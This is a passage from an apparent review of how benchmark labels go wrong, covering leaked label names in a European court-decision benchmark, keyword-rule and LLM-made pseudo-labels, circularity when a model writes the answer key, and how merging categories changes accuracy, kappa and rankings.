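The largest drop was in the Dutch cell, where Qwen3 32B's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 52.3%, barely better than always giving the same answer. On the same documents, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 100% to 66.9% and Claude Sonnet 5 from 100% to 99.9%. Sonnet's only significant drop across the six cells was 4.2 points on the Czech judgments, and its accuracy changed by less than a point in the other five.

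The scan was a poor guide to how much the models depended on the names. It solved 84% of the French court-type cell, but masking the names there lowered the models' scores by a median of only 1.1 points, so most models could recognise the court in other ways. In the Polish cell, masking reduced the scan's score to 33%, while the models still scored 57% to 71%. Before masking, the models had scored only slightly higher than the scan. An earlier version of the paper took this as a sign that they were looking up the answer too, but methods with similar accuracy can work differently.

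Some of the losses occurred because the scoring program reads only the first line of a reply, and Haiku answered in several lines more often when the names were missing. In the Lithuanian cell, such replies rose from 89 to 226 out of 997. Llama 4 Maverick had the same problem with the French court types. Multi-line replies do not explain the large drops in the Dutch cell, where Haiku almost always answered on one line.

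Masking may also make a text harder to understand, whichever words are removed. Masking the same number of unrelated words would help check this, but the paper reports no such test. Sonnet's accuracy hardly changed, which shows that the masked documents still contain enough information to answer the questions, but the placeholders could still cause other difficulties for weaker models.

### How leakage hid a leading model

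Ovcharov counts a model as the leader in a cell only if it is significantly more accurate than each of the others. With the label names visible, only two of the twelve cells had a leader. Qwen3 235B led on the form of French decisions and Mistral Large 3 on the type of Lithuanian cases. Sonnet, Qwen's closest rival in the French cell, was wrong on 24 documents that Qwen got right, and right on 6 that Qwen got wrong. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 700.

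With the names masked, both cells still had a leader, but in both it was Sonnet.

| Cell | Model | Names visible | Names masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| French decision form | Qwen3 235B | 77.5% | 65.7% |
| French decision form | Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.2% | 74.5% |
| Lithuanian case type | Mistral Large 3 | 98.6% | 88.6% |
| Lithuanian case type | Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.8% | 95.7% |

A simple calculation shows how leakage can hide such differences. Suppose that the printed name gives every model the answer on a share s of the items, and that a model would get a share a of the remaining items right. Its accuracy is then

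accuracy = s + (1 − s) × a

If s is 0.9, a model with a = 0.95 scores 99.5% and one with a = 0.55 scores 95.5%, so a 40-point difference in accuracy without the name becomes a 4-point difference in the reported score. In the Dutch cell, the gap between the best and worst models was 0.6 points with the names visible and 47.6 points with them masked.

Leakage of this kind shrinks the gaps between models but does not by itself reverse their order. The order reverses only if the printed name also affects the models differently, for example because one model is better at using it or because it misleads a model that would otherwise have been right. When leakage has made the gaps small, even a slight difference can put the weaker model ahead.

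Sonnet came first in five of the six masked cells but significantly beat every other model in only two. The six cells that Ovcharov did not mask had no leader. Ovcharov considers them the better evidence that the models are about equally good, although some may contain leakage that a search for English words would miss. The comparison included no GPT or Gemini models, and Ovcharov did not repeat the masking with worked examples in the prompt.

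### Clues that survive masking

A model can score high on masked text without reasoning about law. Half of the documents in the Dutch cell are opinions from the office of the Procurator General at the Dutch supreme court, and the other half are court rulings. Ovcharov masked the word for "opinion" but not the name of the office, and reports that the models that still do well in this cell rely on that name. Sonnet's 99.9% therefore mostly shows that it can tell which institution wrote a document.

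Other cells contain similar clues. Lithuanian case numbers have prefixes that are associated with certain types of case. The 2021 decision of the Cour de cassation includes a *pourvoi* number, the number of an appeal to that court, so a reader can identify the court from it.

One round of masking can test only the clues that somebody thought to remove. *ArtifactLinker* (2026), which studies the prediction of links between scientific artifacts such as datasets, masks the artifacts' descriptions in four cumulative levels. It first removes evaluation scores, then dataset names, then information about the type of task, and finally other identifying names and phrases, such as claims to lead a ranking. Between the second and last levels, the average precision of language models fell from 0.820 to 0.738 (1 would be perfect), a drop that a benchmark designer who stopped at the second level would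 have missed. The scores of methods that used the network of known links hardly changed.

Ovcharov describes masked accuracy as an upper limit on what a cell measures beyond looking up names. This holds for a model like Sonnet, whose remaining score includes other shortcuts. The masked score may be too low for a model that the placeholders confuse or that loses points because of the format of its answers.

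Among these tasks, predicting the outcome of French cases comes closest to legal reasoning, because the model sees the facts but not the ruling. Sonnet had the best score, the 44% mentioned earlier, which corresponds to a kappa of only 0.31 since the majority baseline is 32%. It was not significantly better than the runner-up.

Ovcharov recommends publishing three figures for every cell: the majority baseline, the result of a scan, and masked scores for several models. The first two take almost no effort to produce. Several models are needed for the masked scores because anyone who had tested only Sonnet would have concluded that the label names hardly mattered.

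### A portal header and a leftover category

Court names and types of judgment are part of a decision, but some leakage comes from data collection. Every Lithuanian document in the benchmark came with a header from the national court portal that stated the case type and subject categories, which were the answers to both Lithuanian tasks. Ovcharov removed the header, which reduced the number of documents with this leak from all 1,000 to 58. The scan's accuracy on case type fell from 75% to 49%, and Ovcharov reran the models on the cleaned text. This fault is easier to fix than the others because the header is not part of the decision, but people can only notice it by looking at the exact text the models receive.

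Metadata can also be a poor label when nothing has leaked. For the form of French decisions, the registry uses *autre* ("other") for whatever it has not put in another category. In this cell, 165 of the 787 decisions (21%) have that label. Every model got between 0% and 2.4% of these 165 right.

The 165 decisions include two very different groups, one of which is the 52 issued by first-instance courts. *Jurisprudence* (2024), an open-source collection of French decisions, contains a record of this kind from December 2023, in which the court dismissed all of the claimants' demands in a social security case. The registry lists its form as "Autre" ("other"). French first-instance courts normally issue a *jugement*, which is not one of the benchmark's options, so "other" is a defensible answer that a careful model could reach by elimination.

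Another 112 come from the Cour de cassation. In substance they are ordinary judgments of that court, or *arrêts*, and *arrêt* is one of the options. The models answered *arrêt* for 109 to 122 of the 165 decisions. Many of these answers were right and the label was wrong if the task is to identify the form of a decision. If the task is instead to reproduce the registry's category, the label is correct by definition, but the text gives a model no basis for choosing it.

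A model that gets none of the 165 *autre* decisions right can score at most 622 / 787 = 79%, and the best model's 77.5% is close to this limit. Without these decisions, accuracy ranges from 69% to 98% instead of 54% to 78%, so much of the apparent difficulty of this cell comes from one category. Ovcharov reports both sets of figures, which is better than quietly dropping the category, because designers can make any benchmark look easier by removing items they have seen models fail. In this case, the court and the content of a decision show that it is an *arrêt*, which is a reason to drop the category that does not depend on the models' answers.

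### Records that no longer fit current standards

A field can also become outdated when the definitions behind it change. The labels for the PubChem bioassays discussed earlier come from older database entries, some of which conflict with one another or with the current standard vocabulary. Van Weesep and colleagues therefore call them "silver labels" and describe a model's score as agreement with existing records rather than accuracy.

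Van Weesep and colleagues took their labels for assay format from several sources. Outside contributors had annotated some assays in PubChem, and the curators of ChEMBL, a database of published results, had labelled others. A project called BARD had labelled about 1,000 assays using the standard vocabulary. The researchers consider BARD the most reliable source because scientists who had worked on the original experiments reviewed its labels. Of the 236 assays labelled by both BARD and ChEMBL, 24 (10%) had conflicting labels.

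The source of the labels can change the ranking of models. In one test, Van Weesep and colleagues compared the models' answers with 226 labels from outside contributors and with 191 labels from BARD.

| Model | Agreement with outside contributors | Agreement with BARD |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.0% | 80.1% |
| GPT-4o | 66.8% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 65.5% | 87.4% |
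| GPT-OSS 20B | 65.0% | 83.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.9% | 85.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 64.6% | 82.7% |

Gemma 3 ranks first by the outside contributors' labels and last by BARD's. The samples are small, so the order of models with similar scores means little, but differences in how the two sets use "cell-free" and "biochemical" plausibly explain Gemma's change in rank. BARD classifies 22 assays as "cell-free" and the contributors only 2. Gemma identified just 9% of BARD's cell-free assays and labelled far too many assays "biochemical". The contributors used that label much more often than BARD did, so Gemma's frequent use of it raised its score on their labels.

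Van Weesep and colleagues also examined the 43 assays in their main test where most models' labels differed from ChEMBL's. BARD had labelled 29 of these, and the models' labels matched BARD's in 17. A senior curator from industry reviewed 17 of the 43 assays, mostly ones where the models' labels differed from every available label. The curator accepted the models' answer at once in 6 cases and after seeing the models' evidence in 6 more. In 4 cases the curator found the models' answer plausible but did not settle on a label, and in 1 case the curator agreed with ChEMBL's label.

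One of these assays measures whether substances stop the yeast *Candida albicans* from growing. It has "cell-based" in its title, and the curator first chose that label. The models chose "organism-based", which fits the standard vocabulary because single-celled organisms count as organisms there. The curator changed the label after reading the models' reasoning. The models made the curator's original mistake with the malaria parasite *Plasmodium falciparum*. Several of them noted that it is a single-celled organism but still answered "cell-based".

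The review is evidence that some of the old labels are wrong, but it involved only one expert. In 6 cases the curator needed to see the models' evidence first, so the models may have influenced the new labels, which would then not be independent of the systems being tested. ChEMBL also produced some of the old labels with automatic rules, so not all of them reflect a person's judgement.

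## Pseudo-labels made by text rules and by language models

Many registries record which court decided a case but not who won it. When the field a task needs is missing, designers can have a program produce a label, called a pseudo-label, from the item's own text. The program may follow fixed rules, such as looking for the word "dismissed", or it may be a language model.

### How a keyword rule labels a judgment

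*NyayaAnumana and INLegalLlama* (2024) presents a dataset of 702,945 Indian court cases for predicting whether appeals succeed. Its compilers had downloaded almost 2.3 million documents, far too many for people to read, so they labelled the cases with text rules. In outline, the rules are:

1. Keep only the last 750 words, where a judgment usually states the decision.
2. Find a key term ("appeal", "petition" or "case") and examine the words around it.
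3. Assign label 1 (accepted) for words such as "allowed" or "granted", and label 0 (rejected) for words such as "dismissed" or "rejected".
4. Swap these two labels if a negation such as "no" or "not" stands close to the key term.
5. Assign label 2 (partly accepted) if a word such as "partly" shows that only some of the appeals succeeded.

The sentence "No appeal is allowed" shows why the fourth rule is necessary. The word "allowed" gives label 1, but the "No" next to "appeal" changes it to 0, which is correct.

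A common closing sentence is "The appeal is dismissed with no order as to costs." The word "dismissed" gives label 0. But "no" is the fourth word after "appeal", so a program that checks five words on either side of "appeal" swaps the label to 1. The court rejected the appeal, but the answer key lists it as accepted because of a "no" that refers to the costs.

A narrower window would correct the label for this sentence but not for "The appeal, for the reasons given above, is not allowed", where "not" is the seventh word after "appeal". No width works for both, because the window must be shorter than four words to label the first sentence correctly and at least seven words long to label the second. A programmer could instead check for a negation directly before "allowed" or "dismissed". That rule labels both sentences correctly but fails on "We see no ground on which the appeal can be allowed."

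The published description gives neither the width of the window nor an error rate. One of its examples of a rejection is "The appeal has no proper evidence and hence we reject it", where "no" is two words after "appeal". Either the program has a condition that the description omits, or it labels this example as accepted.

Text rules can also damage the documents themselves. In ILDC, an older Indian dataset, a preparation script replaced "co." with "company" and so turned "concerned" into "companycerned". This probably happened because a full stop in a search pattern stands for any character, so "co." also matches the "con" in "concerned". A classifier trained on the newer dataset scored 83% on that dataset's Supreme Court cases and 72% on ILDC. The compilers think such faults contributed to the drop, though differences between the two sets of labels may have too.

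### Parsers in the Ukrainian benchmark

The Ukrainian benchmark described earlier has both registry labels and labels made by rules. Ovcharov took the type of case and the form of judgment from the state register. To label the outcome, a parser splits each decision at the standard words for "established", which introduces the facts, and "decided", which introduces the ruling. It then assigns one of six outcomes, such as "granted" or "denied". Other patterns identify the laws a decision cites by matching standard abbreviations such as "ст. 625 ЦК України" (Article 625 of the Civil Code of Ukraine). These patterns found an average of 7.5 citations per document.

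As a check, Ovcharov had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label 50 decisions by outcome and 50 by subject area. The original subject labels came from using keywords to sort the register's categories into 22 groups. Claude agreed with 70% of the outcome labels and 58% of the subject labels. With only 50 decisions in each sample, the 95% intervals are about 56% to 81% for outcomes and 44% to 71% for subjects. Ovcharov concludes that roughly 30% of the outcome labels may be wrong and attributes the disagreement about subjects to cases that fit several categories.

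Both conclusions go further than the check allows, because Claude can be wrong too. Comparing a model's answers with the key is also how one tests a model. Without worked examples, the seven large models in the benchmark scored between 44% and 51% on subject areas. Claude's 58% could mean that it did better than all of them, or that 42% of the labels it checked are doubtful. Somebody would have to read the decisions to find out which interpretation is closer to the truth.

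It is also unclear whether anyone checked the citation labels, because the main text gives the 70% for outcomes and the datasheet at the end of the paper gives it for citations. All eleven models, from 3 billion to 675 billion parameters, have an F1 between 0.32 and 0.39 on the citation task, which is oddly uniform. Ovcharov takes this as a sign that finding citations requires only pattern recognition, but large models should then do it well. Another possible explanation is that the answer key is incomplete. If a decision cites ten laws and the patterns catch only the five in standard form, a model that lists all ten has an F1 of 0.67 (recall 1, precision 0.5), while a model that lists only those five has a perfect score. Comparing a few dozen keys with the decisions would show how often the patterns miss citations.

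### Why rule errors reward some models

A text rule makes the same mistake whenever the same wording occurs, whereas a human annotator's mistakes are scattered. Suppose a test has 500 accepted and 500 dismissed appeals, and 100 of the dismissals end with "no order as to costs". If the rule labels those 100 as accepted and the other 900 cases correctly, a lawyer who reads every case correctly scores 90%, while a model that has learned to associate the phrase with "accepted" can score 100%.

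Models can easily learn such associations if they train on cases labelled by the same rule. *NyayaAnumana and INLegalLlama* splits its cases with a single outcome into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. Its best classifiers matched about 90% of the labels for some courts, which shows that they can predict the rules' output. How well they predict the courts' decisions depends on how often the rules are right, which nobody has measured.

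Wording also varies between courts. If one high court uses the formula about costs more often than another, more of its cases have the wrong label, and a comparison of the two courts partly reflects how their judges write.

### Relabelling CT-RATE with a language model

Language models handle negation much better than keyword rules do, so designers now use them for tasks that once relied on rules. The program behind the older CheXpert labels often missed a "no" in a radiology report. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a current model could find such mistakes in CT-RATE, a public dataset of chest CT scans. The dataset's labels are derived from radiologists' reports and record whether each of 18 findings is present.

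GPT-5.4 read 24,434 reports and labelled each of 18 findings as present or absent, producing 439,812 labels. Its instructions were to use only the text and to count suspected findings as present and unmentioned ones as absent. Its labels agreed with the original ones in 96.4% of cases (kappa 0.884). Agreement was at least 92% for 17 findings but only 79.4% (kappa 0.309) for lymphadenopathy, or enlarged lymph nodes, which accounted for almost a third of all disagreements.

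A radiology fellow then compared 200 of the disputed labels with the reports, and a board-certified radiologist confirmed or changed each decision.

| Finding | Original label | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 right | Original right | Both acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other findings | absent | present | 37 | 13 | 0 |
| The other findings | present | absent | 35 | 12 | 3 |
| Lymphadenopathy | absent | present | 47 | 2 | 1 |
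| Lymphadenopathy | present | absent | 44 | 6 | 0 |

If these proportions hold for all roughly 15,900 disagreements, replacing every original label with GPT-5.4's would correct about 12,000 errors and introduce about 3,000 new ones. This estimate excludes errors that GPT-5.4's labels share with the original ones, because the review covered only disagreements.

Yamagishi and colleagues also had 100 random reports labelled by hand for all 18 findings. Measured against these 1,800 hand labels, the original labels were 97.6% accurate and GPT-5.4's were 98.4% accurate. A majority vote of GPT-5.4, its smaller version and DeepSeek V3.2 was 98.6% accurate. The average improvement is small, and it is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap, but the improvement for lymphadenopathy is clear.

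Part of the problem with lymphadenopathy was its definition. The original label was "present" even for some reports that mentioned only small lymph nodes and did not call them enlarged. A model that reported disease whenever it detected a small node would have scored well on those scans. As with the chest X-rays discussed earlier, a label can agree with the report and still be wrong about the patient's condition.

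### Circularity

When a language model produces the reference labels, a tested model may make the same mistakes as the labeler, and the benchmark counts those mistakes as correct answers. This problem, called circularity, is most likely when the labeler and the tested model are the same model, come from the same developer or were trained on similar data.

Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, demonstrated an extreme case with search systems. Their data came from TREC, an annual evaluation campaign in which research groups submit ranked lists of documents for the same queries. Human judges had graded how relevant the documents were, and so had UMBRELA, an evaluator based on a language model. For the 60 best submissions, the two sets of grades led to similar rankings. They disagreed about which of two systems was better in about 8% of pairs, which corresponds to a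 Kendall's tau of 0.84:

tau = 1 − 2 × share of pairs in opposite order = 1 − 2 × 0.08 = 0.84

The researchers then re-sorted every system's results by UMBRELA's grades, as if each system had UMBRELA built in, and scored the new lists with both UMBRELA's grades and the human grades. The share of system pairs ranked in opposite order under the two sets of grades rose to 18%, and tau fell to 0.63. Among the top 20 systems, tau was only 0.44, which means that about 28% of the pairs were in opposite order. On a measure where 1 is a perfect ranking, twelve systems scored above 0.95 under UMBRELA's grades but between 0.68 and 0.72 under the human grades.

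The near-perfect scores are expected, because a list sorted by the answer key can lose points only for relevant documents that the system never found. Real systems seldom have the exact key, but one of the original submissions included an evaluator based on a language model. That submission scored 0.81 under UMBRELA and 0.63 under human grades. This is a single system, so other features may explain some of the gap.

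Re-sorting results by UMBRELA's grades improved the scores based on human labels, so it makes sense to build such an evaluator into a search system. The scores become misleading only when the same evaluator also supplies the labels.

Circularity also penalises models that are better than the labeler, because a model that answers correctly where the labeler is wrong is marked wrong. Dietz and colleagues quote the researcher Soboroff's warning that a model which writes the answer key becomes a ceiling on performance.

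Designers often defend model-made labels by showing that they rank systems in the same order as human labels. Dietz and colleagues cite a study of conversational systems in which the two rankings were identical, although the correlation between individual labels was as low as 0.12 for one measure. A ranking can be correct even when many labels are wrong, if the errors affect the systems equally. The same labels may rank the next generation of systems incorrectly, because those systems may have more in common with the model that made the labels.

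### Do reference errors affect all models equally?

*Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 Mini to write 57,750 engineering questions with reference answers. Seven models answered about a tenth of the questions. Three other models then graded these answers from 1 to 5 by comparing them with the references. GPT-5 had the highest average grade (4.48), ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 (4.31) and DeepSeek V3.1 (4.30).

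Naser and colleagues argue that errors in the references affect all models equally, so they don't change the ranking. This holds only if all models are equally likely to repeat the errors. GPT-5 is the most likely to repeat them, because it is a larger model from the same family as GPT-5 Mini, which wrote the references. They also argue that the question writer, the tested models and the judges have no training process in common. However, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 and one of the judges, GPT-4.1 Mini, all come from OpenAI. The ranking was the same with each of the three judges, which is good evidence that the OpenAI judge did not favour GPT-5. It is only weak evidence that the references did not favour GPT-5, because all three judges used the same ones.

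Their next argument puts a limit on the number of bad references. If a reference is wrong, they reason, strong models will give the correct answer and the judges will mark it down. Only 1.7% of the items had scores of 3 or lower from the strongest three models. If no other references were wrong, the possible damage would be small. A grade can be off by at most 4 points in either direction, so the gap between two models' averages could be off by at most

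0.017 × 8 = 0.14 points

This is less than GPT-5's lead of 0.17. But the description suggests that an item counts only when all three models score low. If so, the method misses every error that GPT-5 repeats, because GPT-5 scores high on those items. Circularity would account for the whole lead only if repeated errors gained GPT-5 3 points over Claude on about 6% of the items (0.17 / 3). Nothing indicates that such errors are this common, but the 1.7% does not rule it out. Naser and colleagues plan to have experts check a sample of the references, which would test this directly.

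### A test for same-family advantage

*Sci2Pol* (Wu, Furnas and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark on writing policy briefs from scientific papers, includes a task in which a model decides whether a paper supports a claim. GPT-o3 wrote the claims and their labels. To check whether models score higher on labels written by a model from their own family, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 write a second set of claims and labels, then tested one model from each family on both sets.

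| Author of the claims | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3 | 98.6% | 99.0% | 0.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.9% | 89.0% | 2.1 points |

DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than GPT-4o on both sets of claims, and both models scored lower on the claims written by DeepSeek-R1. Wu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o had no special advantage on the claims written by GPT-o3.

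The test is too small to show whether models do better on claims written by a model from their own family. DeepSeek-V3's lead over GPT-4o grew by 1.7 points when a DeepSeek model wrote the claims, which is consistent with such an advantage. The published margins imply a standard error of about 1.7 points for that growth, so it could be chance, but the data are also compatible with an advantage of several points. The lead shrank when measured by relative errors, since GPT-4o made 35% more errors than DeepSeek-V3 on GPT-o3's claims and 19% more on DeepSeek-R1's. Scores on GPT-o3's claims were close to 99%, which left little room for an advantage to show.

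They also replaced GPT-o3 with a third company's model, MiniMax-M2, in two writing tasks. With Gemini as the judge, the scores of three tested models changed by less than a point and their order stayed the same. But only 20 of the 85 reference texts in each task were made by a model, so most of the references did not change.

### What 90.3% agreement with people means

*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can determine if a scientific paper supports a peer reviewer's claim about it. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each labelled 800 claims as supported, partially supported, not supported or not determined, and a person decided when the two models disagreed. The team produced one set of labels from the discussion between authors and reviewers, and another from the paper itself. They also compared their labels with human ones.

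Two trained annotators then labelled 300 of the claims by hand. The labels made from the discussion matched their consensus in 90.3% of cases, and only 1% had the opposite meaning. This agreement is good for the procedure as a whole, but it overstates what the two models can do alone, since a person had to break the tie on about 40% of the benchmark's claims.

GPT-5-mini was also one of the tested models, so the published scores are a small test of circularity. The table gives the accuracies when a keyword search selects the passages that the model sees.

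| Model | Labels from the discussion | Human labels | Labels from the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9% | 30.0% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.9% | 27.3% | 41.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.0% | 27.0% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.4% | 25.7% | 39.3% |
| o4-mini | 23.4% | 24.3% | 49.1% |
| Majority baseline | 38.8% | 35.7% | 44.9% |

The models are in the same order in the first two columns, so helping to make the labels did not raise GPT-5-mini's rank. In the third column, the best and worst models swap places. The same two models labeled the claims for the first and third columns, but from different evidence, and the two sets of labels agree on only 175 of the 800 claims. For example, an author may concede a criticism that the paper does not clearly support. In this benchmark, the choice of evidence changed the ranking far more than the choice between human and model labelers.

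The table is still weak evidence against circularity, because no model beats the majority baseline in the first two columns. A model's rank in those columns may therefore depend mostly on how often it chooses "partially supported", the most common label.

### Are reviewers independent of the labels they review?

A popular compromise is to let a model suggest labels and have experts review them, as radiologists do for REVEAL-CXR (January 2026), a benchmark of chest X-rays. The radiologists' expertise does not make their judgments independent of a label they have already seen. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw a model's answer before judging were significantly more likely to agree with it, even when it was clearly wrong. The researchers expect fatigue to make this worse.

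A low correction rate can therefore mean that the labels are accurate or that the reviewers missed errors. In *Sci2Pol*, two political scientists reviewed each of 2,756 items that GPT-o3 had written and corrected three labels. The labels may well have been that accurate, because GPT-o3 wrote most of these claims to fit a given label, which is easier than judging an existing claim. But if the reviewers noticed only half of the errors, we would expect about 6 in total, and if they noticed one in ten, about 30.

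Designers can estimate d, the share of wrong labels that reviewers catch, by planting errors, as Dietz and colleagues suggest. If they secretly change 40 labels and the reviewers catch 30, d is about 0.75. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because obvious errors, such as swapping "pneumonia" for "broken rib", are easier to catch and would make the estimate too high.

Review also affects which errors remain. Suppose a labeling model mislabels 5% of X-rays and reviewers catch 60% of the errors. The final labels are 2% wrong, and all the remaining errors are ones the model made and an expert accepted. A radiologist who labels the same images without seeing a suggestion might be wrong on 4%. The reviewed labels are more accurate, but they may be worse for comparing models. If one tested model repeats all the remaining errors and another avoids them, they create a false gap of 4 points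 in favor of the first. For a yes-or-no finding, radiologist errors unrelated to the tested models' errors would create no such gap on average and shrink real gaps by only 8%.

CT-RATE allows a rough comparison between asking radiologists to choose between two existing labels and asking them to assign labels themselves. When they chose between labels, they picked GPT-5.4's in about four out of five disagreements, after weighting for the large share of lymphadenopathy. When they assigned labels themselves, for the 100 random reports, GPT-5.4's labels had about 14 fewer errors than the original ones. If the two sources disagreed at the usual rate, on about 65 of the 1,800 labels, GPT-5.4 was right on about 40 of them, or three out of five. The sample is small enough for chance to explain much of this difference. The radiologists may also have known which label came from GPT-5.4, since Yamagishi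 and colleagues do not mention hiding it.

A better design for a benchmark like REVEAL-CXR would have some radiologists label a random subset of images before seeing any suggested labels. Comparing their labels with the reviewed labels for the same images would show how much the suggestions affect the labels.

### The argument for metadata

In the European benchmark, Ovcharov left cells empty rather than fill them with generated labels. The argument for this preference is that metadata labels are independent of the tested models, they come from an institution with authority over the facts, and anyone can trace them to a record. Pseudo-labels lack at least one of these advantages. If so, a metadata label is better evidence than a pseudo-label wherever designers have a choice.

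Metadata errors are less likely than a language model's errors to match those of one particular model family, because a court clerk who fills in a field has no connection to GPT-5 or Claude. But labelling errors can favour a model without any such connection. A keyword rule's errors, for example, favour models that react to the same words. Records can have the same effect, as with the bioassay labels that matched Gemma 3's loose use of "biochemical". Clerks may also begin to fill in fields with the help of language models, and registries do not necessarily disclose this.

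The claim that an institution has authority over a label is strongest when the institution's act creates the fact the label records, as when a court publishes a ruling as a leading decision. The claim is weaker for fields that only describe a document, and the authority does not extend to labels that a designer derives from the field. For example, Ukraine's register has authority over its 4,106 subject categories, but not over the keywords used to reduce them to 22.

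Such descriptive labels, even official ones, are sometimes less accurate than a model's. In the bioassay review described earlier, a curator eventually accepted the models' answer in most of the cases reviewed. CT-RATE is a less direct example, because its original labels were themselves extracted from reports. A difference between a model's label and the official one is a good reason for a person to look at the evidence, but it does not justify replacing the official label automatically. The original CT-RATE label was right in 25 of the 97 general disputes that had a single right answer.

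**Traceability.** A reader can look up the recorded court type of a French decision in the registry, but the registry seldom explains why a clerk chose that category, and its entries can change without notice. Labels from a text rule are easier to trace, because anyone can rerun the rule and find the word that caused an error. Labels from language models are the hardest to trace. A model can give reasons for a label, but the reasons may also be wrong, and Dietz and colleagues point out that companies change or withdraw models, sometimes without notice. Designers can reduce this problem by saving the exact model version, the prompt and the passage each label is based on.

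Using only metadata as labels also limits what a benchmark can test. In the Ukrainian benchmark, the type of case comes straight from the register, and all seven large models identify it with over 96% accuracy. Predicting the outcome from the facts is much harder and closer to legal reasoning, but its labels depend on a parser, so a designer who rejected all pseudo-labels would have to drop this task.

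The argument therefore supports using a registry field when it records the target itself. When no such field exists, a pseudo-label can be good enough if people have labelled a random sample without seeing the pseudo-labels and the designer publishes the error rate for each class. Dietz and colleagues also suggest reserving one family of models for labelling and keeping it out of the test. Some bias may still remain because the training data of different models overlap. They consider a majority vote of several models more robust if none of them is related to the system under test.

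## How fine the labels should be

Someone has to choose the number of categories before labelling begins. The French court task has three, and separating the commercial and labour courts from the general courts of first instance would make it five.

A function g maps each of the five fine labels to exactly one of the three coarse labels. For example, g(commercial court) = *tribunal*, g(labour court) = *tribunal* and g(court of appeal) = *appel*. The list of three is coarser because each of the five fine categories fits entirely inside one of the three.

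### What merging does to a score

Suppose a model has already answered with fine labels, and the scoring program applies g to both the answers and the reference labels. Accuracy cannot fall, and the proof takes two lines:

1. If an answer ŷ equals its label y, then g(ŷ) = g(y).
2. Every item that was correct with fine labels is therefore still correct with coarse ones.

Accuracy rises if some wrong answers land in the same group as the label. Let w be the share of a model's errors that stay inside the right group. Then

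coarse accuracy = fine accuracy + w × (1 − fine accuracy)

Merging labels cannot lower the majority baseline either, because the proof also applies to a program that always gives the same answer. Higher accuracy after merging is therefore not enough by itself to show that the coarse labels are better.

Merging categories can lower kappa and macro-F1. Warrens (2010) proved in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories* that merging one pair of categories can raise kappa and merging another pair can lower it. For example, a test set might contain 45 first-instance decisions, 45 appeal decisions and 10 decisions of the highest court. A model labels all the first-instance decisions correctly, but it assigns 5 appeal decisions to the highest court and 5 of the highest court's decisions to the courts of appeal. Merging the first-instance and appeal courts into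 "lower courts" leaves all 10 errors in place, so accuracy stays at 90%, but kappa falls from 0.83 to 0.44 and macro-F1 from 0.80 to 0.72.

| Measure | Three classes | Two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Majority baseline | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

Merging labels can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one model labels 80% of the items correctly, and all its errors are between groups, such as mistaking labour courts for courts of appeal. Merging leaves its score at 80%. Another model labels 70% correctly, and all its errors are within a group, such as mistaking labour courts for commercial courts. Merging raises its score to 100%. The second model is 10 points behind on the fine labels but 20 points ahead on the coarse ones. Which model is better depends on whether anyone needs to know which kind of first-instance court issued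 a decision.

The proof applies only when the predictions are fixed. If the evaluator instead asks the model a new question with coarse options, accuracy can fall. In *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, Joy (2026) tested Jev, a commercial service that returns a choice with probabilities, on 1,000 requests from CLINC150, a dataset of requests sorted into 150 intents and ten domains. Jev chose the right intent for 91.0% of the requests. Converting those intents into domains would have given the right domain for at least 91.0%. When Joy asked Jev for the domain directly, it was right for 68.3%. For a request about paying an electricity bill, Jev correctly chose the intent "pay bill" but then chose "utility" as the domain, while the dataset files bill payments under "banking". Asking for the domain tested whether Jev could guess how the dataset's designers had grouped the intents.

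Using broader labels even reversed the ranking of the two systems on TREC, a set of 500 factual questions sorted by the type of answer they require. With 50 fine types, Jev scored 72.2% and Laya 28.8%. With six broad types, Jev scored 76.6% and Laya 89.2%.

Merging a model's fine-grained labels into broad classes often gives a better score than asking the model for the broad classes directly. Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, compared the two procedures on 36,308 Reddit comments labelled with one of 27 emotions or "neutral". With four broad classes, merging gave a higher macro-F1 for five of six small models. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 0.44 with merging and 0.35 when asked directly. Anyone who reports a benchmark score for broad classes therefore has to state which procedure produced it.

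### Word senses that experts cannot reproduce

The most detailed recent evidence on granularity comes from word sense disambiguation, the task of choosing which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. Most English tests use WordNet, an electronic dictionary that divides words into very fine senses. It has separate senses of "week" for any seven consecutive days and for seven consecutive days starting on Sunday, and separate senses of "however" for concession and for contrast.

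Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, built a corrected test set called lexEN from 4,917 items in a set that other researchers had corrected in 2022. Eight variants of GPT-5.5 answered every item, and the team flagged the 363 items on which at least six variants rejected the label. Three professional lexicographers then reviewed these items independently. They saw the sentence in context and all the WordNet senses, and could answer that no sense fitted. They did not see the existing label, but the interface highlighted senses that earlier annotators or models had marked as plausible, which may have influenced them.

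If at least two lexicographers chose the same sense, it became the label. This happened for 307 items, and the label changed for 211 of them. The other 56 items were removed from the test set, 27 because at least two lexicographers judged that no answer was possible and 29 because no sense had a majority. In one removed item, a writer wishes that politicians were "mute", but WordNet's only sense for the adjective is being unable to speak because of deafness.

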